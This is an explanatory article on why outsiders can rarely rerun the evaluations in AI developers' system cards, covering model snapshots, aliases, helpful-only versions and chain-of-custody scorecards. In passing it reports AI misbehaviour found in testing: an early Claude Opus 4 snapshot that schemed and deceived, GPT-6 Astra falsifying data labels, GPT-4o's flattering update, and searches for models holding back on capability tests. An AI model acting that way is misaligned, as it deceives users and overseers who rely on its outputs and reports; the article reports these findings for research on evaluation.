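# Access to the exact model snapshots that AI developers evaluated

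## Model snapshots and why a rerun needs the same one

OpenAI, Anthropic and other companies that build large language models test them before release and publish the results in a system card, a document that comes out with the model. These evaluations measure, among other things, how well a model writes code, how often it refuses harmful requests and whether it could help someone make a weapon. Customers, researchers and regulators rely on the results and sometimes want to check them with a rerun, which means carrying out the developer's evaluation again.

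Rerunning an evaluation requires the model that the developer tested, and outsiders often cannot get it. The developer may never have released that version, may have since replaced it with another under the same name, or may have withdrawn the model altogether. A product name like GPT-4o usually covers many versions but sounds like the name of one, so the problem is easy to miss.

### From training to release

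A language model consists mostly of numbers called weights, often billions of them, which training adjusts until the model produces useful text. The developer of an imaginary model, Heron, starts training in November and saves a copy of the weights, called a checkpoint, every few days. By the end of January there are about thirty checkpoints.

The developer then trains the latest checkpoint further, along two branches. On one, the model is trained to follow instructions but refuse harmful ones, and on the other it is trained only to follow instructions. The second branch produces what developers call a helpful-only version, which they use to find out what the model could do for someone who had got past its refusals. The developer picks versions from both branches to test or release, and each version kept unchanged for such a purpose is a snapshot. The developer sends one early snapshot to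 an outside laboratory in February and releases the final one on March 10.

The system that the public gets on March 10 includes more than a snapshot. A filter checks each request to Heron for dangerous subjects. The developer's software then adds a system prompt, a set of standing instructions placed before the user's words, and runs the weights on particular hardware with particular settings. The served configuration is everything that answers the request, including the snapshot. The safeguards are the parts meant to prevent harmful use (refusal training, filters, monitoring). Heron's chat app and its API, the interface through which other programs send requests, have somewhat different served configurations.

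| Version of Heron | What the system card reports from it | Can the public query it? |
|---|---|---|
| About thirty training checkpoints | Nothing | No |
| Helpful-only snapshot, February | Capability in biology and cyberattacks | No |
| Early snapshot with refusal training, February | The outside laboratory's findings | No |
| Final snapshot without filters, March | Refusal rates, coding, mathematics | No |
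| Final snapshot as the API serves it | Resistance of the whole system to misuse | Yes |
| Final snapshot as the chat app serves it | Nothing | Yes |

Most of Heron's system card, then, concerns versions that no outsider can query. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes a similar family of versions in a real release. The two products have identical weights. Fable is available to everyone and has extra safeguards in biology and cybersecurity, while Anthropic limits direct access to Mythos to people and organisations it has vetted. Anthropic took snapshots at various points in training and reports results from the final ones unless it specifies otherwise. One exception is a test on influence campaigns, in which the helpful-only variant of Mythos 5.1 scored within the range that Anthropic associates with the second tier of its harmful manipulation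 threshold. Anthropic classed this result as inconclusive, and outsiders who want to settle the question don't have access to that variant.

Even the released weights may be reachable only through safeguards that were absent from the test. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a benchmark of difficult safety prompts that OpenAI ran without system-level safeguards to see how the model itself behaves. Anyone who sends similar prompts through the public API tests the model and its safeguards together. Public routes to the same product can also behave differently. When the classifiers around Claude Fable 5 flagged a request, the apps passed it to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, but the API blocked it by default, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 with major gains*.

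### What a model name leads to

Outsiders reach a model by its name, which can be an alias that the provider can point to a different snapshot, or a pinned identifier that the provider says will always lead to the same one. On release day, Heron's API accepts both `heron` and `heron-0310`, and both lead to the same snapshot. In May, the developer finishes an improved snapshot and points `heron` to it, while `heron-0310` still leads to the original.

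A model's name alone does not show whether it is an alias or a pinned identifier. According to Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning*, a page of its developer documentation, `claude-sonnet-4-5` is an alias for the most recent dated snapshot of that version. `claude-sonnet-4-6` is a pinned identifier, because Anthropic dropped dates from its identifiers with the 4.6 generation. In July 2026, OpenAI's *Changelog* recorded that `gpt-5.6` was an alias for `gpt-5.6-sol`. But OpenAI's developer page *GPT-6 Astra* lists only one name under "snapshots and aliases", the undated `gpt-6-astra`.

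A pinned identifier also doesn't necessarily fix everything that affects a model's behaviour. Anthropic promises constant weights for each identifier, but warns that the request router, safety classifiers and sampling logic can change, occasionally with small effects on behaviour. OpenAI has gone further, promising not to make changes that affect a pinned model's outputs. Angermeir, Amougou and colleagues (2025) quote that promise in *Reflections on the Reproducibility of Commercial LLM Performance in Empirical Software Engineering* and note that there is still no evidence of how far it holds in practice.

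### Three explanations for a failed rerun

Suppose Heron's system card reports that the model refused 460 of 500 harmful requests, or 92 per cent. In June a graduate student sends the same 500 requests to `heron` and counts 405 refusals, or 81 per cent. A model can answer the same request differently on different occasions, but with 500 requests chance alone would rarely produce a gap of more than about four points, and this gap is eleven points. Either the developer's figure was wrong, the student's method differed from the developer's, or the student tested a different model.

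Developers sometimes publish incorrect scores or descriptions of their methods. On September 22, 2026, nineteen days after publishing the GPT-6 Astra card, OpenAI revised the model's scores on HealthBench, a medical benchmark, because it had misconfigured the earlier runs. An outsider who had run the benchmark correctly before the revision could have seemed to be wrong. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 originally said that the model did best on a test named Vending-Bench at the "max" effort setting. Two days after publication, Anthropic corrected this to "high". A reader who had followed the original text would have rerun the test with the wrong setting.

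GPT-4o is the standard example of a model that changed. In April 2025, users noticed that it had become unusually agreeable. OpenAI traced this to a training update that gave too much weight to short-term signs of user approval, and rolled the update back within four days. Ristea and Mavroudis (2026) observe in *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* that, because the name GPT-4o stayed the same throughout, researchers who had tested the model days earlier could not know whether their findings still applied.

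A score depends on the method *m* and on the system *s*, which includes the snapshot and its configuration. If the system is the same in both runs, the student can ask the developer for its prompts and grading instructions, match the methods, and test again. If the scores still differ, the published figure was wrong. If the system may have changed, matching the methods can't settle the question, because a remaining difference would fit a wrong figure and a changed model equally well. The developer can answer every failed rerun by saying, perhaps correctly, that the student tested another version. A rerun that agrees with the card is also weaker evidence, because a later snapshot might refuse 92 per cent of the requests even if the original never did.

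It is harder to say how often this spoils real research. Angermeir and colleagues tried to repeat 18 software engineering studies that had used OpenAI models and could not fully reproduce any of them. But thirteen failed because their code or data was incomplete or would not run, so the result reflects poor archiving at least as much as changing models. Two of the five that ran seemed partly reproducible.

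An approximate version is good enough for some purposes. A hospital that wants to use Heron in June should test June's Heron, whatever the card reported in March. Anyone checking whether the published claim was right needs the exact snapshot.

### Bound and unbound claims

Ristea and Mavroudis offer terms for discussing this, based on a comparison with software security. An auditor who examines a device's built-in software records its hash, a short string computed from the file that in practice changes whenever the file does. Anyone can later compute the hash of their own copy to check whether the audit covers it. A hosted AI model is identified by a name instead, which doesn't let users check whether an audit covers the model they are using.

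Resolution is the step from an identifier to the particular system configuration it refers to. An identifier has referential stability if it always resolves to the same configuration within some context, which can be a period, a country, a group of users or a mixture of these. A claim is bound if its identifier resolves to an actual system and is stable across the whole context in which people will use the claim. Otherwise the claim is unbound.

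In symbols, let *I* be the set of identifiers and *S* the set of system configurations, and let ⊥ stand for "nothing found". A resolution is a mapping

r : I → S ∪ {⊥}

and r(i; c) is what identifier i leads to on occasion c. Stability over a context C, written stable(r, i, C), holds when r(i; c) is the same for every c in C. A claim about the system that i identifies, for use in C, is bound when

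stable(r, i, C) and r(i) ≠ ⊥.

The second condition is needed to exclude withdrawn names, which count as perfectly stable because they consistently lead to no model.

Now take the claim "`heron` refuses 92 per cent of these requests". Call the configuration of March s₁ and the one that replaces it in May s₂. Then

r(heron; March) = s₁ and r(heron; June) = s₂.

The claim is bound for use within March, since everyone who queries `heron` then reaches s₁. It is unbound for use from March to June, though it may still be true that s₁ refuses 92 per cent. Ristea and Mavroudis split any such claim into two assertions, that some configuration had the property and that the system people now reach under the name is that configuration. In June the second assertion is false, and nobody who has only the name can reach s₁ to check the first.

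If the system card had cited `heron-0310`, the claim might have stayed bound, depending on what counts as the same configuration. If the developer leaves the weights of `heron-0310` alone but tightens the filter in April, the result is plainly a different system for a claim about refusals, but probably not for a claim about arithmetic. Ristea and Mavroudis count a component as part of the configuration if it may materially affect the behaviour under test, which is open to dispute in every case. On a strict reading, where any change of software or hardware counts, hardly any claim about a hosted model would stay bound for long, because they found that OpenAI's field for identifying the configuration took dozens of values even under dated names. A looser reading keeps more claims bound, but somebody has to judge which changes matter, and the people best placed to do that work for the provider.

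### Why nobody can rebuild the snapshot from its description

An outsider who lacks the tested snapshot cannot recreate it by training the model again. System cards do not give enough detail about the training to repeat it. Anthropic, for instance, describes the training data of Fable 5.1 only as a proprietary mix of web text, public and private datasets and synthetic data. Even with the developer's data, code and settings, retraining would produce a different model.

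Training typically begins from random weights and takes the data in a random order, and a great many sets of weights fit the same data about equally well. Which of them a particular run arrives at is partly an accident. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) this property of a training process has the name underspecification, and the paper's central observation is that models with equal scores on held-out test data often behave very differently in real use. A related term is model multiplicity. Black, Raghavan and Barocas, whose definition *The Cost of Arbitrariness for Individuals* (2024) follows, use it for models that are equally accurate at a task but differ in their internals. *Rashomon Sets and Model Multiplicity in Federated Learning* (2026) includes a formal version that fits the present problem well. Two models h₁ and h₂ exhibit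 multiplicity if

δᵢ(h₁, h₂) ≤ εᵢ for every performance measure i, but δᴹ(h₁, h₂) > εᴹ,

where each δ is a difference between the models and each ε is the largest difference one is willing to overlook. The models are close on every measure of performance, and apart on some further measure M, such as their individual predictions.

A rebuilt Heron could therefore match the original's average scores and still refuse different requests. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) compared which prompts small models refused. The correlation was about 0.98 between models built on one pretraining run, 0.84 when they repeated the run from the same random seed, and 0.81 with a new seed. Reusing the seed helped very little because the arithmetic of graphics processors varies slightly from run to run. These models had only a billion weights,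 so the exact figures may differ for larger ones.

Cen and Alur (2024) make the same point about auditing in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*. They consider what an auditor could learn from the training data, the training procedure, or the model's architecture without its weights. Each can be useful, for example in exposing careless handling of data, but many models that behave differently can have any one of these in common. Only access to the trained model itself avoids this problem.

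### What stands between an outsider and the tested snapshot

- The published result may not identify its snapshot. OpenAI cautions that the figures for older models in the GPT-6 Astra card may come from later versions of those models than the ones it tested at launch.
- The developer may never have released the snapshot. Anthropic has outside evaluators test different iterations of a model, "with harmlessness training, without it, or both".
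- The name may lead somewhere else by now. The scorecard in *Silent Updates* (2026) rates providers on whether a user can pin an exact version and whether they document which version an alias stands for. Without such records even a public scandal can be hard to trace. After reports in December 2025 that xAI's model Grok could generate harmful images, it remained unclear, Ristea and Mavroudis write, which version had produced them and which version xAI deployed as the remedy.
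- The provider may have retired the snapshot, which means ending public access to it. A notice, known as a deprecation, usually comes first. OpenAI's *Deprecations* page records one of June 2, 2026, which gave users of three image models until December 1.

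## Finding which snapshot a published result describes

Outsiders have to know which snapshot a developer tested before they can ask for it. The search takes four steps, starting with the system card.

1. Find the name that the card uses for the model next to the result itself. The tables may use different names from the title.
2. Look for a pinned identifier that corresponds to this name, in the card or in the developer's API documentation.
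3. Check whether the API still offers that identifier.
4. Check whether the result came from that snapshot or from another, and with which safeguards and settings.

The student who wants to rerun Heron's refusal test finds the 92 per cent result listed under the name "Heron". One of the two names in the API, `heron-0310`, has the same date as the card, so it probably points to the snapshot tested, and the API still accepts it in June. But the developer measured refusals without the filter that the API applies, so the student probably has the right weights in the wrong configuration. The biology results came from a helpful-only version, which has no name in the API.

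If the developer's API no longer offers a model, a cloud company that hosts it still may. Anthropic retired Claude 3 Haiku from its own API on April 20, 2026, but *Silent Updates* records that Amazon's hosting service, AWS Bedrock, listed the model until September 10, 143 days later. But a host's copy can behave differently. Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service applies a default content filter that OpenAI's own API does not have.

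### How often the trail can be followed

In *Silent Updates*, published in August 2026, Sophia Abraham and Ben Bucknall scored nine developers on how well they document model changes. The developers were OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI, Mistral, DeepSeek, Cohere and AI21. The Silent Updates Scorecard has 29 questions on topics such as version names, changelogs, model retirement and the link between evaluations and deployed models. Abraham and Bucknall also scored seven hosts, companies that serve models through their own APIs, on four separate questions. They used only public documentation, terms of service and ordinary API access.

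A single rater scored the developers, citing more than 270 pieces of evidence. A co-author then checked whether the evidence justified each score, but did not score the developers independently. Seven of the questions concern the traceability of safety evaluations.

| What the developer provides | Developers, out of nine |
|---|---|
| Quantitative safety metrics | 7 |
| A new safety evaluation when it updates a model | 6 |
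| Safety comparisons between successive versions | 6 |
| Safety comparisons between variants, such as standard and mini | 6 |
| A pinned identifier for the snapshot it evaluated | 1 |
| A way to link an API response to the evaluation of the snapshot that produced it | 0 |
| A content policy tied to a particular version | 0 |

Most of these developers test their models and publish the results, but they rarely identify which snapshot they tested, even though five of the nine have documented identifiers that customers can pin. Only Anthropic named a pinned snapshot that it had evaluated, and Abraham and Bucknall regard even that as a partial success.

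The total scores are a poor guide to whether an outsider can check anything. OpenAI has the most points, 23 out of a possible 37. Cohere has the highest percentage because two questions about chatbots did not apply to it, but its terms of use prohibit benchmarking. The totals also depend on one person's judgement, and nobody has measured how closely a second rater would agree. The zeros are more reliable, because a single counterexample would overturn each one, and Abraham and Bucknall searched for counterexamples in current documents, archived pages and system card appendices.

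Anthropic's zero for linking an API response to an evaluation depends on how strictly one reads the rubric. The criterion is whether public information is enough to match the deployed model to a published safety evaluation. Under a looser reading, Anthropic might have scored a point, because someone could match the name `claude-opus-4-7` in an API response to the card for Claude Opus 4.7. Abraham and Bucknall gave no credit for this because the provider itself fills in the model name, and no public mechanism checks that name against the weights, system prompt and classifiers in use.

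### Four outcomes of the chain-of-custody test

Abraham and Bucknall also tested the chain of custody, the checkable link from a published result to the snapshot tested and the system now served. For each developer, they took the most recent public safety evaluation and checked whether it identified a unique version, whether the API still offered that version, and whether the methods were clear enough for an outsider to repeat. The test has four possible outcomes.

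| Outcome | What an outsider finds | How it could happen with Heron |
|---|---|---|
| Chain established | The version, access to it and the methods | The card cites `heron-0310`, the API accepts it, and the developer has published the requests and grading instructions |
| Version unspecified | No unique identifier | The card refers only to "Heron" |
| Version inaccessible | An identifier that no longer works | The card cites `heron-0310`, but the developer has retired it |
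| Methodology underspecified | Too little detail to repeat the test | The card cites `heron-0310`, but the developer keeps the grading instructions private |

Each outcome calls for a different request to the developer. If a card doesn't specify the version, the developer could fix that with one sentence. An inaccessible version takes more work, because somebody has to keep the weights and make them available. A missing method may be awkward to publish if the test contains dangerous material. A card can have several of these faults at once, and a reader who has no version name can't check whether that version is accessible.

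Abraham and Bucknall found no complete chain at any of the nine developers. Another 2026 paper, *The Model You Evaluated Is Not the Model Being Served*, from the machine learning conference ICML, reached a similar result for seven providers that develop models and six that host them. It checked their public documentation for a versioned name for what the developer evaluated, an identifier in the API for the version being served, and a clear account of which changes lead to a new evaluation or narrow the earlier safety claims. None of the 13 provided all three.

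The second paper broadens the sample, but it is safer not to count the two as independent confirmations, because both rely on public documentation and share much of their vocabulary, including "silent updates" and "chain of custody". Both also measure what providers disclose, so a developer could keep perfect internal records of every snapshot and still fail by their measures.

### GPT-5 and a name without a date

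OpenAI's system card for GPT-5 has safety scores by category for several variants. According to Abraham and Bucknall, OpenAI calls the systems it evaluated `gpt-5-thinking` and `gpt-5-main`. Its API offers dated snapshots such as `gpt-5-2025-08-07`, but the card does not connect the two sets of names. The search therefore stops at the second step, and the outcome is "version unspecified".

An outsider could reasonably guess that `gpt-5-thinking` is the snapshot dated August 7, 2025, the day OpenAI launched GPT-5. But OpenAI may have run some of the tests on a slightly earlier snapshot. If the outsider's scores differ from the card's, a wrong guess is one more possible explanation, and the outsider can't rule it out without OpenAI's help.

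OpenAI named its models the same way later that year. Its *Update to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025), which covers GPT-5.2, calls the two models `gpt-5.2-instant` and `gpt-5.2-thinking`. These names are enough for a customer choosing between the variants, but a reader can't use them to tell the December version of a variant from a later one.

### Claude Opus 4.7 and the highest of several scores

The search gets further with Claude Opus 4.7, for which the first three steps succeed. Its identifier, `claude-opus-4-7`, is pinned even though it has no date. According to Abraham and Bucknall, Anthropic states in the system card that it ran the evaluations on the final released snapshot. The identifier was also easy to find outside Anthropic's API, since Google Cloud listed it as generally available in June 2026.

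The fourth step is where it gets complicated. Some of the card's dangerous-capability scores are the highest that any of several internal snapshots achieved, and these include versions without safeguards. The released snapshot may have produced the highest score, or it may have done much worse. If it was among those tested, then

s_released ≤ max(s₁, s₂, …, s_k),

where s₁ to s_k are the scores of the k snapshots. The published figure puts a ceiling on the released snapshot's score in that test but doesn't reveal the score itself.

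The highest of several scores also tends to be above a typical score, even when the snapshots are equally good. Suppose Heron's developer gives a test of 100 questions to four snapshots, each of which has an even chance of answering any question correctly. Each snapshot should score about 50, give or take five points by chance, and the best of the four will score about 55 on average. A student who tests only the released snapshot will probably get a lower score than the one on the card, although neither the student nor the developer has made a mistake.

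Developers have a good reason to publish the maximum. When they test whether a model could help someone build a weapon, underestimating the model is the more dangerous error, and one snapshot may do badly for reasons that have little to do with its knowledge, such as a tendency to refuse. A rerun can still be informative. If the released snapshot scored far above the published maximum, the developer's test probably missed something. A lower score is more likely but harder to interpret.

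Anthropic also mixed snapshots when it searched for signs that a model had held back in dangerous-capability tests. *Claude Opus 4.6*, thezvi's newsletter review of an earlier system card, quotes Anthropic's description of the search at length. Anthropic drew 1,000 transcripts at random from two partly trained snapshots, the final snapshot, and a helpful-only snapshot, and had Claude Sonnet 4.5 grade them. A rate calculated over all the transcripts would not describe any single snapshot. An outsider with access to the final snapshot could repeat only part of the work, and would need separate results for that snapshot to compare against.

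The Claude Opus 5 card of July 2026 labels its versions more helpfully. It reports that the helpful-only version fell well short of running an influence campaign by itself, while the fully trained model continued to refuse. It also compares claude.ai with the API and reports that the safety instructions in claude.ai's system prompt improved the handling of harmful requests. A reader can see that these findings concern different versions and configurations, even without a pinned identifier for each.

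### The steps applied to GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI published the GPT-6 Astra card on September 3, 2026, some months after Abraham and Bucknall consulted the documents they cite. The card mostly uses the product name, but one table has the column heading `gpt-6-astra`, the exact name that customers send to the API.

The second step works less well, because OpenAI's developer page doesn't make clear whether this undated name is a pinned identifier or an alias. If it is an alias, the reader has no name for the September version.

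The fourth step matters most here, because the results come from quite different arrangements.

| Result in the GPT-6 Astra card | What OpenAI or its partner tested |
|---|---|
| Resistance to a fixed set of jailbreaks | The main model without production safeguards |
| Safety for users under 18 | The model with its protections for that age group |
| Resistance to hidden instructions, tested with Gray Swan | A "safeguards-enabled checkpoint" |
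| Deception and sabotage, tested by Apollo Research | A "near-final, representative version" |
| Misbehaviour in simulated internal coding work | The model with the production software and system prompt of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent |
| Ability to solve tasks without written reasoning | The model at a setting that OpenAI has no current plans to offer |

OpenAI describes these differences fairly openly, and for some results in enough detail to plan a rerun. One test measured how often models caused unintended outcomes, such as unauthorised purchases, in realistic workplace software. OpenAI ran it with and without a confirmation policy, which tells the model when it must ask the user for approval, and noted that users get the policy by default. The rate for GPT-6 Astra was 3.0 per cent with the policy and 3.4 per cent without it. For the older GPT-5.6 Sol, it was 8.0 per cent with the policy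 and 18.8 per cent without it. Rerunning the test on Sol without the policy would therefore give more than twice the rate that applies to ordinary users.

Apollo's result is harder to match to a snapshot. In a simulated research task, the near-final Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, against 36 of 100 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Suppose an outsider repeats the task through the API and counts 60 falsifications in 10,000 runs. That is too many to attribute to chance if the true rate is 17 in 10,000, but safeguards in the API or further training between Apollo's version and the released one could have changed the behaviour. Apollo also had two days with a checkpoint whose chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before it answers, was visible. An outsider who sees only the answers could count the false labels but couldn't repeat Apollo's measurement of how often the model's reasoning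 mentioned being tested.

"Representative" is OpenAI's judgement that the remaining changes were unimportant. That may be right, and small changes are unlikely to reverse the comparison with Sol because the gap between 0.17 and 36 per cent is so large. But they could substantially affect the exact rate of a rare behaviour.

OpenAI updated some of its alignment tests after publication, and on September 22 it added Astra's results on the new versions in an appendix. An outsider rerunning a test therefore has to match the test version as well as the model version. The figures for older models may come from later versions of those models, so the outsider has to identify the GPT-5.6 Sol snapshot separately.

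### Why a card may leave the snapshot out

Developers have reasons to describe related models together. GPT-5.2's safety measures were largely the same as those of GPT-5 and GPT-5.1, so OpenAI published an update to the earlier card. OpenAI later added appendices to the GPT-6 Astra card on two related models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, and on an agent product that runs on Astra. Repeating the shared material in separate cards would have made it harder to see how each model differed.

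A description of shared training or policy can reasonably apply to a whole model family, but a measurement comes from running a particular version. For example, Anthropic jointly credits Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 with the strongest cyber capabilities of any model it has released, though Fable's safeguards may block the tasks that would show this.

Another reason to test a near-final snapshot is that waiting for the final one would leave outside testers less time before release, and Apollo's three days with Astra were already short. Testing the earlier version can be the better choice for safety, even though the results are less exactly tied to the released product.

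Developers could also object that a name in a card proves very little. *Technical Innovations for AI Policy 2026*, from the AI safety organisation FAR.AI, summarises a talk in which Bucknall himself stressed this problem. A provider can switch between checkpoints, serve a compressed version at busy times or update the model without notice, and users have no reliable way to tell. He compared this to the early internet, where a sender could put a false source address on a message. Similarly, the provider writes the name in an API response, and the user has to trust it.

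A pinned identifier doesn't prove which model was served, but publishing it is still useful because it tells outsiders which snapshot to ask for and gives later checks something to compare the served model with. If the developer names one snapshot and serves another, that is a definite error that someone could discover. The host Replicate uses a stronger identifier, labeling each deployment with a hash of its contents.

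### What a system card should state

Developers would help readers most by stating which snapshot produced each result, since one card can include results from half a dozen versions. Heron's developer could do this in a short table.

| Result | Snapshot | Safeguards during the test | Available to the public? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 92 per cent of harmful requests refused | `heron-0310` | Refusal training, no filter | Only with the filter |
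| Highest score on cyberattacks: 61 | Helpful-only snapshot of February 9; `heron-0310` scored 48 | None for the helpful-only snapshot; refusal training for `heron-0310` | `heron-0310` only, with the filter |
| Outside laboratory's findings | Early snapshot of February 12 | Refusal training, no filter | No |

Labels are worth publishing even for snapshots that the public will never get, because they show which results belong to the same version and let an auditor request a specific snapshot. The second row also solves the problem of the maximum, because it includes the released snapshot's own score. Developers should be able to collect this information easily, since their staff had to select a snapshot to run each test. Dated labels would reveal a little about the training schedule, which a developer might prefer to keep private, but a neutral code would identify the snapshot just as well.

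The settings belong there too, and developers currently report them poorly. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) collected about 102,000 published results for 5,816 models. For 96.5 per cent of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric, at least one basic item needed for a rerun was missing, such as the prompt template or the temperature, a setting that controls how much the model's answers vary. Where a developer and an outside group had both reported on the same thing, the outside groups had supplied 16.6 per cent of the items and the developers none.

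The collection was harder to assemble because the same model could appear as `gpt-4`, `gpt-4-0613` or "OpenAI GPT-4". Reuel and colleagues map such variants to one entry, which is sensible for comparing scores broadly. But anyone tracing a snapshot needs the original names, because of these three, only `gpt-4-0613` identifies a dated version.

A card should also say which later changes would prompt the developer to test again. Abraham and Bucknall suggest three triggers. A large shift in capability or refusals would require a full new evaluation, a smaller measurable drift in behaviour would require updated documentation, and a change to a component such as the system prompt or a classifier would require an entry in a public log within a fixed time. They offer their numerical thresholds only as illustrations, and developers would surely argue about them. But even a rough rule, printed beside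 the snapshot's name, would help the student in June decide whether the card from March still describes the model they are using.

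## Getting access to versions that were tested but never released

Suppose Heron's developer publishes such a table. The student learns that the outside laboratory tested a snapshot from February 12 and that the highest cyberattack score came from a helpful-only snapshot from February 9. Neither is available through the API. The developer dropped the February 12 snapshot because further training produced a better one, so sharing it would mostly be an inconvenience. It withholds the February 9 snapshot because that version helps with harmful requests and could be dangerous to share.

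### Early checkpoints

Training often continues while outsiders test a model, so the version they test may be out of date by release day. According to the system card for o1, OpenAI measured refusals on the version it released on December 5, 2024, but the outside testers and the tests for dangerous capabilities used a near-final checkpoint. OpenAI wrote that the training in between had improved how the model followed instructions and formats, and judged that the earlier results still applied. That judgment is plausible, but readers couldn't check it because they could query only the released version.

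The difference between versions mattered much more for Claude Opus 4, in 2025. Apollo Research tested an early snapshot and found that it schemed and deceived so often that Apollo advised against deploying it. Anthropic attributed most of this behaviour to the snapshot's excessive readiness to obey harmful system prompts, which it had not yet fixed. After testing both versions, Anthropic believed the final model was about as prone to such behaviour as its other recent models. An outsider who ran Apollo's scenarios on the released Opus 4 could therefore find far lower rates of scheming and deception, and this would not show that Apollo had made a mistake.

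Testing an early version can also make a model look less capable than it is. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on April 7, 2026. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports significant improvement on simulated multi-step cyberattacks. AISI later found that the early version it first tested and the final one differed substantially in ability, according to *Cyber Lack of Security and AI Governance*, a post on the forum LessWrong. If the early version was weaker, as is likely after more training, anyone who relied on the first results underestimated the finished model.

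Evaluators also use superseded checkpoints as baselines for newer models. In June 2026, METR (2026), a nonprofit that measures how well AI models carry out long tasks on their own, ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks. Mythos 5 generally did better than an early checkpoint of Mythos Preview, an older model. An outsider would need METR's tasks, Mythos 5 and that early checkpoint to check the comparison.

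METR (2026) published observations of Claude Mythos 5.2, dated September 23, almost seven weeks before Anthropic released the model on November 9. METR calls the model Claude Mythos 5.2 but adds that it calls the same snapshot "Model 3 Early" in another report. Readers can tell only from the second name that METR tested an early version.

Sometimes the unreleased version is a variant that the developer tuned for a particular purpose. In April 2025, Meta released the weights of Llama 4 Maverick for anyone to download and advertised a score of 1417 on LMArena, a site where people vote between answers from two anonymous models. That score, which put Maverick in second place, came from an experimental version that Meta had tuned for conversation and had not released. When LMArena added the released version, it ranked 32nd. People who had downloaded Maverick had an exact, permanent copy of a different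 version from the one that earned the advertised score.

### How long outside testers get

A tester with early access can study a version that the public never sees, but usually not for long. In *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, miclchen collected the testing periods that developers and evaluators have disclosed. Claude Opus 4.6 did the research and miclchen spot-checked it, so some entries could be wrong, though most quote the system card or report they come from. The table gives some of these periods, and its last row comes from METR (2026).

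| Model and release | Evaluator | Time with a pre-release version |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, February 2025 | METR | 7 days |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | METR | 3 weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | AISI | 8 days |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | AISI | 3 working days |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) | One week |
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation | 8 days, two checkpoints |
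| Claude Mythos 5.1, September 2026 | METR | 10 business days |

All of these durations are shorter than the 20 business days that the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI treats as appropriate for most evaluations. But the list covers only cases where the duration was published, so they may not be typical of the industry.

Testers who have only one to three weeks can mostly just use existing tests to look for obvious problems, according to Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*. They rarely have time to design new tests or repeat ones that failed for technical reasons. Apollo, for example, received one checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.6 on January 24 and another on January 26, and Anthropic released the model on February 5. Apollo expected that developing the experiments it needed would take a long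 time, and decided not to give a formal assessment.

Allowing more time also has a drawback, because the developer has to hand the model over earlier. To give the outside laboratory 20 business days before the release on March 10, Heron's developer would have to supply a snapshot by about February 10 and then either stop training or let the snapshot go out of date. Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that a model may change so much over such a period that the tested version no longer represents the released one.

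The developer could reduce this problem by giving the laboratory a day or two with the final snapshot. The laboratory would spend most of its four weeks on the early version, then repeat a small, fixed part of the work on the final one. If the two versions do about equally well on that part, the rest of the findings probably still apply. If they don't, the laboratory knows which results to distrust. This check would miss changes in behaviour that the repeated work doesn't cover, but it would be much better than a general assurance that the early version was representative.

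### Why developers test helpful-only versions

Refusals make it hard to measure what a model can do. Heron's test of cyberattack skills has 100 tasks, and the released snapshot, `heron-0310`, completed 48. Suppose it refused another 20, and tried the remaining 32 and failed. It might have been able to complete all of the 20 tasks it refused, or none of them.

Let *s* be the share of tasks that the model completes, *r* the share that it refuses, and *c* the share that it would complete if it never refused. Then

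s ≤ c ≤ s + r,

which for `heron-0310` means that *c* lies between 48 and 68 per cent. Dividing 48 by the 80 tasks that the model attempted gives 60 per cent, but that estimate is safe only if the refused tasks were about as hard as the others. Models tend to refuse the most dangerous requests, and those may well be harder. Even the upper limit fails if the model sometimes gives a deliberately poor answer instead of refusing openly.

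A helpful-only version avoids most of this difficulty because it attempts everything. Heron's helpful-only version completed 61 of the tasks. Developers need this number to estimate what the model could do if users got past the safeguards or someone stole the weights, and to judge how good the safeguards need to be.

Results from a helpful-only version are still an estimate, because that version is a different snapshot. Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025), in *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations*, call a model without safeguards "pre-mitigation" and one with them "post-mitigation". Developers may train a model to be helpful and to refuse at the same time, rather than adding safeguards to a finished model as these names suggest. In that case, no earlier version without refusals exists, and they have to make one with extra training, which could change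 the model's skills a little. In the paper's tests of Llama 3 models, helpful-only versions refused much less and kept their accuracy on multiple-choice chemistry questions, which suggests that the change can be small.

Developers don't offer helpful-only versions to the public because that would defeat the purpose of the safeguards. Even making one creates some risk, since the developer then has another set of weights to protect from theft and careless handling by staff.

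### Results before and after safeguards

Bowen and colleagues at FAR.AI want developers to publish results from before and after they apply safeguards, because each can be misleading alone. A model may refuse nearly every dangerous request and still be able to cause great harm if somebody gets past the refusals, while a model that answers every such request may be harmless if its answers are useless.

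They illustrated this with four then-current models. They estimated ability with about 400 multiple-choice questions on chemistry that could be relevant to weapons. The questions were mild enough that the models almost never refused them. To test the safeguards, they had GPT-4o rewrite the questions as open-ended requests resembling those of someone trying to make a weapon, and kept the 39 that a safety classifier labelled unsafe. Another automated grader judged whether the models complied.

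| Model | Accuracy on the chemistry questions | Compliance with dangerous requests |
|---|---|---|
| o1 | 70–75% | 10–15% |
| GPT-4o | 70–75% | 50% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 55% | 10–15% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 45% | 10–15% |

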